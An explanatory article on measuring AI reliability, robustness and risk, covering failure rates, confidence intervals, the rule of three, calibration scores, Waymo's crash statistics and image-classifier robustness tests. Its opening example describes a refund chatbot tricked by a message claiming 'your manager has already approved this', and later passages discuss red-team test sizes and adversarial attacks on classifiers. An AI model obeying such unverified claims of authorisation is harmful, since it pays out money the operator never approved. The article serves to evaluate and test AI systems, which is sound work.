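# Metrics and tools for measuring the reliability and risk of AI systems

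## What reliability, robustness and risk mean and how they are measured

Measuring the reliability and risk of an AI system means quantifying how dependably it does its job, how well it copes when conditions change, and how much harm it may cause. AI developers publish these measurements when they release a model, companies need them before they offer a system to customers, and regulators increasingly ask for them. Most of the methods are older than the AI systems they are applied to. Failure rates come from engineering, the methods for estimating the likelihood of harms not yet observed come largely from medicine, and the usual score for probability forecasts dates from 1950.

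*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives standard definitions. It is part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is revising. Reliability is how dependably a system does its intended job over a stated period under stated conditions. Robustness is how well it keeps performing when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

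A system can do well on one of reliability, robustness and risk and badly on another. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 10,000 refund requests a month and gets 50 wrong. That is one error in 200 requests, which many shops would call reliable. Then a customer discovers that the chatbot pays almost any refund if the message begins "your manager has already approved this". The chatbot is not robust, even though it still handles ordinary requests as well as before. Its risk depends on how much harm its errors do. Fifty refunds that are each five dollars too high are a nuisance, while a single reply that contains another customer's bank details could lead to a lawsuit. A chatbot that fails on one request in ten is unreliable, but it does almost no harm if each failure only makes the customer wait for a clerk.

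### What a reliability claim has to contain

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools for which the claim holds) and documented evidence. The statement "Our chatbot is 99.5% reliable" can't be checked on its own because it includes none of these.

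Failure is hard to define. A shop's chatbot fails if it pays a refund that the shop's policy forbids or refuses one that the policy allows. But a definition limited to payments would miss wrong advice, such as the inaccurate information about bereavement fares that the airline's chatbot gave in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Pan and colleagues cite. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and they count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the matter to a person. The last rule seems right, but under it a chatbot could avoid failure by passing every request to a person and doing no work, so the shop should publish the share of handovers next to the failure rate.

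The envelope for the refund chatbot might be messages in English, purchases from the shop's own website, the current refund policy and no deliberate attackers. The evidence would be test results from before the launch and monitoring after it. When the shop changes the model, the prompt or the policy document, Pan and colleagues want the affected parts tested again, because results for the old configuration may no longer apply.

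### Failure rates and confidence intervals

Once the shop has settled what a failure is, the simplest metric is a rate:

failure rate = number of failures ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. It may be requests answered for a chatbot, hours worked or software tools called for an AI agent, and miles driven for a driverless taxi. A count of failures means little without it. Suppose that last month shop A's chatbot made 40 errors in 80,000 requests and shop B's made 10 in 5,000. Shop B's chatbot made fewer errors, but its error rate was four times as high, at 2 per 1,000 requests compared with 0.5. Pan and colleagues complain that operators of AI systems rarely record exposure, which leaves long lists of incidents but few failure rates.

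A rate from limited data is an estimate, and a confidence interval is a range that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. For a share of failures p in n independent requests, the textbook 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

With 50 failures in 10,000 requests, p is 0.5% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36% to 0.64%. With 5 failures in 1,000 requests, p is still 0.5%, but the interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.94%. The 95% means that if someone drew many samples and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

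This formula is crude when events are few, so statisticians then prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a Wilson interval for the success rate of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometry. The model solved 9 of 87, or 10.3%, with an interval of 5.5% to 18.5%.

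### What zero failures can show

The textbook formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because p is then zero and the interval has no width. Twenty trials without a failure would wrongly imply that the system never fails.

Surgeons met this problem long before AI testers did. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded colleagues who were reporting operations without a single death or complication that a simple upper limit exists. It goes by the name "rule of three", and the derivation is short. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

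(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A shop that tests its chatbot 300 times without a failure can say only, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot fails on fewer than about 1% of requests. At 10,000 requests a month, a failure rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 failures.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of the much-cited test set AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 prompts with no harmful output, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined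 had 2,100 prompts. Such tests are adequate for harms that occur about once in a hundred prompts but far too small for very rare ones.

Even these bounds assume independent trials, but test writers often produce prompts by rewording a few templates. A chatbot that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others correctly too, so the extra prompts add less information than independent ones would. The usual correction divides the number of trials, n, by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Three hundred trials then count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats the size of this correction as a first approximation, but positive correlation certainly raises the bound.

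The bound also holds only for the kind of input that the testers used. Testing a chatbot on three hundred polite messages in English gives no bound on how often it fails with angry messages in Spanish. The bound also assumes that the testers noticed the failures that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked whenever a study reports zero events.

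### Severity, and what an average hides

A failure rate treats all failures alike. To bring in their consequences, Pan and colleagues offer a simple measure:

risk ≈ probability of a failure × average severity of a failure

Suppose two chatbots each handle 10,000 requests. Chatbot A makes 50 errors that cost $5 each, so its risk, the error rate times the average severity, is 0.005 × $5, or 2.5 cents per request. Chatbot B makes only 10 errors. Nine cost $5 each, and one costs $20,000 because the reply contained a stranger's bank details. Its average severity is therefore about $2,000, and its risk is 0.001 × $2,000, or about $2 per request. Chatbot B is more accurate, at 99.9% versus 99.5%, but carries about eighty times the risk.

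Pan and colleagues consider this pattern common among AI agents, whose failures are mostly benign and occasionally catastrophic. Risk estimates therefore depend heavily on whether a rare failure occurs during measurement. If B's $20,000 error has a true rate of one in 10,000 requests, there is about a 37% chance that it won't occur in a month of 10,000 requests. After such a month, the shop would estimate its risk at less than half a cent per request, which is far too low. For severe harms, it is sensible to report the worst outcomes separately, along with how much use was observed.

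Averaging over different test conditions is similarly misleading. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers placed an email address in the model's input and checked whether the model disclosed it. The model did so in 0% of trials under a plain request, 51% when the input also contained one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84% with three examples. The mean, 45%, describes none of these conditions and hides the important finding that the model withholds the address under a plain request but discloses it in most trials once given even one example. For this reason, Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who write for the auditing firm Eticas, grade a system by its worst result. However, the worst result depends on how hard the testers pushed, so two systems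 are comparable only if they faced the same pressure.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

A chatbot that hands a request to a clerk when its answer is uncertain needs a measure of that uncertainty, often a stated probability that the answer is right. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the answers are right. Two metrics for calibration are common.

To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the answers. The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average of

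(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zero is the best value for both. Suppose the refund chatbot gets seven out of ten requests right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on the seven right answers, 10% on the three wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

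*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system's calibration error falls to zero if it always reports confidence equal to its overall accuracy, even though right and wrong answers then get the same score. For example, a system that is right 70% of the time could report 70% confidence on every request, which would be useless for deciding which requests need a clerk. The Brier score distinguishes this constant confidence from confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it also falls when a system gets more answers right, so it is not a pure measure of calibration.

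The study of open conjectures shows that a model's forecasts can be badly wrong as probabilities and still be a fair guide to which problems to try first. The model chose 87 problems that it rated as at least 50% likely to be solved. Its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of them. Khaitan and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. Yet a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

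Results on easier questions are better, though uneven. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The headline finding that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated has weaker support, because the two models both scored 0.103. ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score partly because calibration error changes with the choice of bands. They used ten bands and the conjecture study used five, so the two studies' calibration errors are not directly comparable.

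### Whether the test measures the right thing

A score can be calculated correctly and still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that many developers have used to measure mathematical reasoning. A correct answer also requires reading comprehension and plain arithmetic. Scores drop on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the models had seen the originals in training. The paper accepts GSM8K as a generally valid test of grade-school maths but questions its use as evidence of logical reasoning in general. It reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so for most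 of the rest a reader cannot tell whether a gap between two models is more than noise.

External validity is whether a test result holds in real use. It failed in a randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote ten medical scenarios and gave them to three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 people in the UK worked through the scenarios, either with one of these models or in a control group that mostly relied on web searches or its own knowledge. People using a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message had left out important information. The models are now old, and newer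 ones may get more information from a patient, so the 34.5% figure should not be applied to them. Exam scores would not have revealed the problem in the models tested. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions matched to the scenarios, while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenarios themselves.

The refund chatbot has the same problem, because its testers type the order number, the date and the reason, while customers write "it broke, want my money back".

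### Metrics, tools, benchmarks, frameworks and assurance

People who discuss AI measurement often use these words interchangeably, although they stand for different kinds of thing.

| Kind | What it is | For the refund chatbot | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | A defined rule that turns observations into a number | Wrong refunds per 1,000 requests | Crashes per million miles |
| Tool | Software, a test suite, a procedure or guidance for measuring or managing a system | A script that sends test requests and logs the replies | Entries in the OECD's online catalogue |
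| Benchmark | A fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing systems | The same 300 requests put to five vendors' chatbots | GSM8K; AILuminate, which grades chatbot safety |
| Framework | An organised account of what to manage and who should do it | A company policy that lists the risks and names who checks each one | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| Assurance | Gathering and judging evidence that a system has the properties claimed for it | An outside firm examines the logs and decides whether the 0.5% claim holds | Programmes in the United Kingdom and Singapore |

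A law such as the EU AI Act is a further kind of thing, because it can make measurement compulsory without supplying the metric.

Confusing a framework with a metric is the most serious of these mistakes, since a company can adopt a framework in full and still have no measurements. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and acceptable thresholds to human judgment. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 catalogues of AI risks and say that almost all only name the risks. Their example is the leak of personal data, which seven outside frameworks cover. To grade this risk, they had to choose a test procedure, compute a disclosure rate, place it on a severity scale from 0 to 5 and convert the worst severity into a grade from A to E. Galdon Clavell's company, Eticas, sells audits and keeps most of its severity thresholds private, so outsiders can check these steps for the published example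 but not for most other risks.

Metrics are much more developed for some qualities than for others. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) drew on 63 publications to examine how people evaluate AI systems against the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI. The survey found a range of established metrics for fairness, but could offer only starting points for the other six principles, which include technical robustness and safety.

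## Driverless taxis and failure rates per mile

Driverless taxis are an unusually well-measured case of AI reliability in everyday use because one large operator, Waymo, publishes how many miles its taxis drive with nobody at the wheel. Companies in the United States must also report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so anyone can divide Waymo's crashes by its miles and compare the rate with that of human drivers. The hard parts are choosing a suitable group of human drivers for the comparison and judging outcomes as rare as deaths.

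### How many miles it takes to rule out a human death rate

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The study came out four years before Waymo opened its taxi service to the public. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the study, gives the inputs for the simplest case: a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence and no deaths during the test.

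The calculation is the rule of three run backwards. Each mile is a trial, the human death rate gives p = 0.0000000109, and the unknown is the number of miles, n:

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, assuming they caused no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that they were safer at all, because a small difference is hard to tell from luck.

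Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before a public launch. At the time, Paddock told Automotive Fleet, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) reported that month that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed RAND's 275 million in July. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died, and Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths.

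### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo publishes comparisons for more common outcomes. These include every crash of the given severity, whoever was at fault, and count injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the taxi.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
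| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are based on the crash counts that Waymo's percentages imply, about 182, 80 and 3, and they treat the human rates as exact. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes, so Waymo's three are enough to show a large reduction but too few to estimate its size precisely.

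The results for single cities are easier to misread. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. Human drivers covering the same miles would have had about ten in Los Angeles, between three and four in Austin and two in Atlanta. The chance that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have no such crashes is less than 0.01% in Los Angeles, about 3% in Austin and about 15% in Atlanta, so the Atlanta result is weak evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers.

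The reduction also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, while the benchmark predicts 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against a predicted 169, and these made up nearly half of all its injury crashes. The difference in airbag deployments in head-on crashes (9 against a predicted 13) is not statistically significant.

A comparison of driverless taxis with human drivers has to use the same unit for both. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had one crash in 100 miles. A taxi fleet's crash rate is like the per-driver figure, because the fleet's records cover only its own vehicles and miles. For the whole country in 2022, Waymo calculates 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would overstate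 its risk relative to human drivers by about 74%.

### A count by insurance researchers

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, so it is useful to have a second count from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which The Drive describes as a nonprofit backed by the insurance industry. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) first had to deal with differences in which crashes get reported. Until June 2025, NHTSA's order required companies to report practically any physical contact, and one company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers rarely report such minor contact to the police, and they fail to report about a third of crashes that injure someone.

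Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which included many duplicates and described only 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash, which left 736 with usable descriptions. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, or 22%.

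Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas. This is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The judgment about calling the police is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes serious enough for a police report. To match that rate, more than half of the 372 driverless incidents it reported on public roads would have to be that serious, but the researchers put the share at 17%.

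Estimates for individual crash types and cities are much less certain. Waymo's rate of running into the car ahead was 91% lower than the human rate, but the interval runs from 63% to 98% because there were only two such crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's newer data are better evidence on cyclist injuries, with 9 injury crashes compared with 65 expected from the benchmark. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, with two crashes in about half a million miles.

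The study covered too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. They had none in those 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This figure is higher than RAND's partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. A fleet with the human rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, it would average about six. If Waymo had been involved in two over that distance, its rate would be a third of the human one, but the confidence interval would still extend above the human rate. Waymo gives this lack of statistical power as its reason for including deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category instead of reporting them separately.

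### Which human drivers to compare with

The two studies found differences in the same direction but used very different human benchmarks. Both benchmarks leave out freeways. Waymo uses police reports and mileage from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds an allowance for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Teoh and colleagues use whole metropolitan areas and add no allowance. Dividing out Waymo's allowance shows how much the two benchmarks differ for other reasons.

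| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | The same without the allowance | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The two benchmarks are almost the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high even without the allowance, so geography must explain most of the gap. The IIHS benchmark covers the metropolitan area, including Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's taxis stayed roughly within the city, on dense streets where people crash more often. This helps to explain why Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco while the IIHS team found only a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes. Waymo's benchmark seems closer to the driving its taxis do, but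 it depends on a model of where people drive. The IIHS benchmark is simpler, but it probably understates how often human drivers crash on the San Francisco streets where Waymo operates.

For all cities together, the allowance for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%.

Other differences in roads and conditions remain. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Neither study supports a claim about freeways, and Waymo concedes that its cities get hardly any snow. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because public mileage data come as annual averages. This may bias the comparison against Waymo. About 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so its taxis may do more of their driving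 at night.

Some critics want a stricter comparison because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so no one can calculate their crash rate. Teoh and colleagues defend the average as a baseline but add that beating it does not make a fleet "safe".

Another objection is that driverless cars can be empty, whereas a human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt. In the IIHS crashes, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect of empty cars on injury rates using crashes from several driverless operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This adjustment is imperfect,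 because trips with passengers may differ from empty trips in route, speed and time of day.

Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty cars also benefit public safety, as long as they don't add much traffic.

IIHS funded its own study, and insurers have reasons to want accurate crash rates. But the study is not fully independent of Waymo, because its mileage figures come from the company and outsiders cannot verify them. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. Federal rules require the crash reports, and Waymo publishes its data files so that others can repeat the calculation.

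### Repeated failures and software updates

A single failure rate for several years doesn't show whether a fleet is improving. Pan and colleagues estimate how the rate of events per mile changes over time. They treat failures as a recurrent process, meaning the same vehicle can fail, return to the road and fail again. Their data are old and cover disengagements, in which a car left self-driving mode, rather than crashes. Four companies reported the 479 disengagements to California between December 2017 and November 2019.

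For each company, the model is

expected events in month t = miles driven in month t × exp(α + β × t)

Here α sets the starting rate, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. If β is negative, the company has fewer events per mile each month, which engineers call reliability growth.

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate, with 95% interval | Dispersion |
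|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) | 1.12 |

Waymo had the most events and the lowest rate, since it drove far more miles than the others.

The dispersion column measures how much the monthly counts vary around the model. In a Poisson model, the standard one for counts, events occur independently and the variance equals the mean. A month with nine expected events will typically be off by about three, which corresponds to a dispersion of 1. Waymo's counts varied about twice as much and Pony AI's three times as much. Pan and colleagues suggest clusters of bad months, changes in the fleet and changes in the mix of routes as possible reasons. The standard correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of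 the dispersion. Waymo's 2% monthly decline is borderline under the plain Poisson model, but indistinguishable from no change after the correction. Pan and colleagues recommend that a company in this position keep monitoring rather than report progress.

The crash studies also use Poisson assumptions, so their intervals may be too narrow. If crashes were as irregular as Waymo's disengagements, the IIHS interval of 0.25 to 0.40 would widen to roughly 0.23 to 0.45. The main finding would still easily hold, but several of the results by city and crash type would not. Disengagements are only a rough guide to how irregular crashes are, because they depend partly on a test driver's caution and don't include dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupts.

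Software updates make earlier evidence about failure rates out of date. Pan and colleagues treat an update as a repair that may lower or raise the failure rate. Waymo's published rates combine miles from every software release since the service began. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group, and that recent miles make up most of the total.

Both points are fair, but they leave open how much anyone can know about the newest release. At 4 million miles a week, about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or less than four weeks of driving, could show that a release beats the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Showing that it is no worse than Waymo's own record of three such crashes in 271 million miles would take about 270 million miles without one. That is more than fifteen months of driving, and another update would almost certainly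 arrive first. An update that made the taxis three times as dangerous could therefore go unnoticed in the serious-injury figures for months, while the taxis stayed well below the human rate. RAND's conclusion that driving alone is not enough still holds for each new version, so evidence about a new release has to come largely from simulation and other tests before launch. Waymo assembles this evidence into a formal argument called a safety case.

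### Crashes and incidents without a denominator

None of these calculations is possible for Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. In the IIHS sample, Waymo had 89 police-reportable crashes, counting those with a test driver on board, while Cruise had 50 and Zoox had 10, but these counts don't show which company was safest.

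Jang partly avoided this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were hit, whereas the ratio for human drivers is 1. But this method can't measure how often a company's cars crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

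Raw counts from the crash reports can also mislead. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving by itself, so a tow doesn't necessarily mean severe damage. Operators also write the crash descriptions. When Jang had a language model read these to decide which car hit the other, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle.

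The AI Incident Database gathers public reports of harm involving AI, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that draws on news coverage. Neither of these general collections records how much people used the systems involved. If one of them lists 100 chatbot incidents one year and 200 the next, the chatbots may have become worse, people may have used them more, or journalists may have become more interested.

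Such collections are still useful for learning how systems fail, and a single well-documented case can reveal a danger that no one had thought to test for. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify causes but decline to calculate rates from them. They want registries to publish the number of systems in use, along with hours worked or software tools called. Teoh and colleagues make a simpler request for driverless cars, that every operator be required to report mileage by month, place and whether a human was supervising.

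## Image classifiers and tests of robustness

Tests of robustness deliberately change the conditions a system faces and measure how much worse it performs, whereas crash rates measure how driverless taxis perform in whatever conditions they happen to meet. These tests are most developed for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories such as "dog" or "truck". Testers can easily alter thousands of photographs whose correct categories they already know.

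### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

In the technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (TR 24029-1, 2021), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No test can cover every circumstance, so testers following the report begin by stating which changes matter and how they will measure the effect. The report sorts testing methods into three classes, shown here for a classifier that reads traffic signs.

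| Class | Method | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measure performance on specified datasets | How much does accuracy fall on foggy pictures? |
| Formal | Prove a property for a defined set of inputs | Can any change below a given size alter the answer? |
| Empirical | Run trials, observe and use expert judgment | Did the system behave acceptably during a month on the road? |

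The word "empirical" causes confusion because machine-learning researchers use it for tests in which an attacker tries to fool a classifier, while ISO/IEC uses it for methods that involve subjective assessment and may not be reproducible. A draft of the third part of the ISO/IEC series, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (2025), classifies attack tests as statistical methods.

ISO/IEC also distinguish robustness from stability, which is how little a system's output changes when its input changes. A classifier that labels every picture "truck" is perfectly stable, but its labels give no information about the pictures.

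### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C is the best-known statistical test of everyday robustness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it. The test applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each kind has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

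Fog hides more of a picture than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. For a corruption c, with E(s, c) as the error rate at severity s,

corruption error = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet]

Suppose a classifier's error rates in fog are 30%, 34%, 40%, 48% and 58%, and AlexNet's are 55%, 62%, 70%, 78% and 85%. The classifier's corruption error is the ratio of the sums, 210/350 = 0.6, usually reported as 60%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors over all 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

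| Network | Error on unaltered pictures | mCE | Brightness | Fog | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 68 | 75 | 98 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 69 | 78 | 91 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 57 | 66 | 89 |

VGG-19 beats ResNet-18 on unaltered pictures but has a worse mCE, so ordinary accuracy is not a safe guide to accuracy on corrupted pictures.

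A classifier can also have a low mCE because it is more accurate in general. ResNet-50's error rate is 55% of AlexNet's on unaltered pictures and about 77% of AlexNet's on corrupted ones. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative mCE, which uses how much each classifier's error rate rises when pictures are corrupted. By this measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNet networks, and perhaps a slight decline. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures mainly because they were more accurate overall.

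The average also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each by how often it occurs in the real world. Images from a warehouse camera never contain snow but may often have motion blur, so the camera's buyer can ignore the snow score and look at the one for motion blur.

Developers could lower a network's mCE by training it on the same 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this, partly because earlier work found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare networks for other kinds. A later test, ImageNet-3DCC, uses the geometry of the scene to produce 12 corruptions that are more realistic. It can help reveal networks that do well on ImageNet-C only because their developers tuned them to it.

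### Accuracy under attack

Fog is not aimed at anyone's classifier, but an attacker can search for the particular change that fools it. Researchers usually run this test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The attacker may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which rarely alters what a person sees in it. The metric is

robust accuracy = pictures that the classifier gets right and no attack turns wrong ÷ all test pictures

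Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tester's failed. The rule of three does not apply here, because it assumes random trials and an attack is a directed search.

For years, many published defences looked strong because the attacks on them were weak. The usual attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD calculates how a small change in each colour value would affect the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. PGD then moves the values in the direction that raises the loss and trims any change that exceeds the limit.

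In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two reasons why PGD can fail. First, its steps have a fixed size, which may be wrong for the network under test. Second, when a classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the effect of each small change on the loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if a small change would fool the classifier.

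A defence can make attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) fail without making the classifier any more robust. Multiplying all of a network's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) by a large positive constant leaves every label the same but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which can reduce the gradients PGD relies on to zero. Croce and Hein tested a published network whose gradients were almost all zero, and PGD achieved little against it. After they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

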